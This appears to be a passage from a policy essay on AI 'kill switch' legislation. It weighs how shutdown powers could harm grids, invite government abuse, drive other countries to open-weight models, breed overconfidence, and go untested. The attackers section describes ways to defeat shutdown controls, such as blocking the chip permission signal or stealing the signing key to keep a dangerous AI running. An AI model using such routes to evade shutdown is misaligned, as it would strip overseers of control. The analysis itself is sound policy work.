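In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason for legislators to choose the length of the waiting period themselves, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

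### How the safeguards could do harm

Stopping a system can be dangerous. Perez notes that an escalator that halts suddenly can injure the people on it, and that anyone can press the button without cause. Cutting off an AI that helps run a power grid could do far more damage, especially if the alarm was false. It therefore makes sense to require more certainty for larger shutdowns. A monitor could pause one running copy automatically, while stopping all of a company's systems might require several officials to agree. Requiring more certainty adds to the response lag for the shutdowns that already take longest, and drills can recover only part of the delay.

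Governments could also abuse a shutdown power. The administration that issued the June order against Anthropic was already in dispute with the company and published no legal basis for the order. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a report to Congress and allow a court to review an order. But almost any serious malfunction could count as an AI pursuing an unintended goal, so a hostile official could usually find a pretext. If the secretary did not answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days, the request would count as refused under the bill. Congress could limit the danger without slowing the first response by making each order lapse after two weeks unless a court renewed it.

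Other countries have noticed that the US could cut off their AI. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology. Governments that fear a kill switch have a reason to use open-weight models or build their own. If US officials use a shutdown power too freely, they could therefore reduce the share of the world's AI that they can switch off.

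The switch would also attract attackers. A hostile state that could block the permission signal to a country's chips could disable its data centres without bombing them, and criminals might demand a ransom to let the signal through. Someone who stole the signing key could keep a dangerous AI running after the authorities had withdrawn its permits. Splitting the key among several institutions makes theft harder, but it also gives attackers more places to interrupt permit renewals. Even without tampering with the equipment, a competitor could try to make a rival's model cause an incident that forced officials to shut it down.

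The last danger is that people will trust a switch too much. Mark Beall, whose organisation supports the Kill Switch Act, argued in Lieu's press release that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects companies that can shut down their agents to release them sooner and use them where more is at stake. If a switch halved the chance that a dangerous agent kept running, but companies used agents in twice as many dangerous places, the expected harm would be the same and more of the economy would depend on agents.

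Beall's argument also assumes that companies' shutdown mechanisms work. The Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, but its text does not require them to test it. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of finding it. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its shutdown mechanism was broken and still be within the law.
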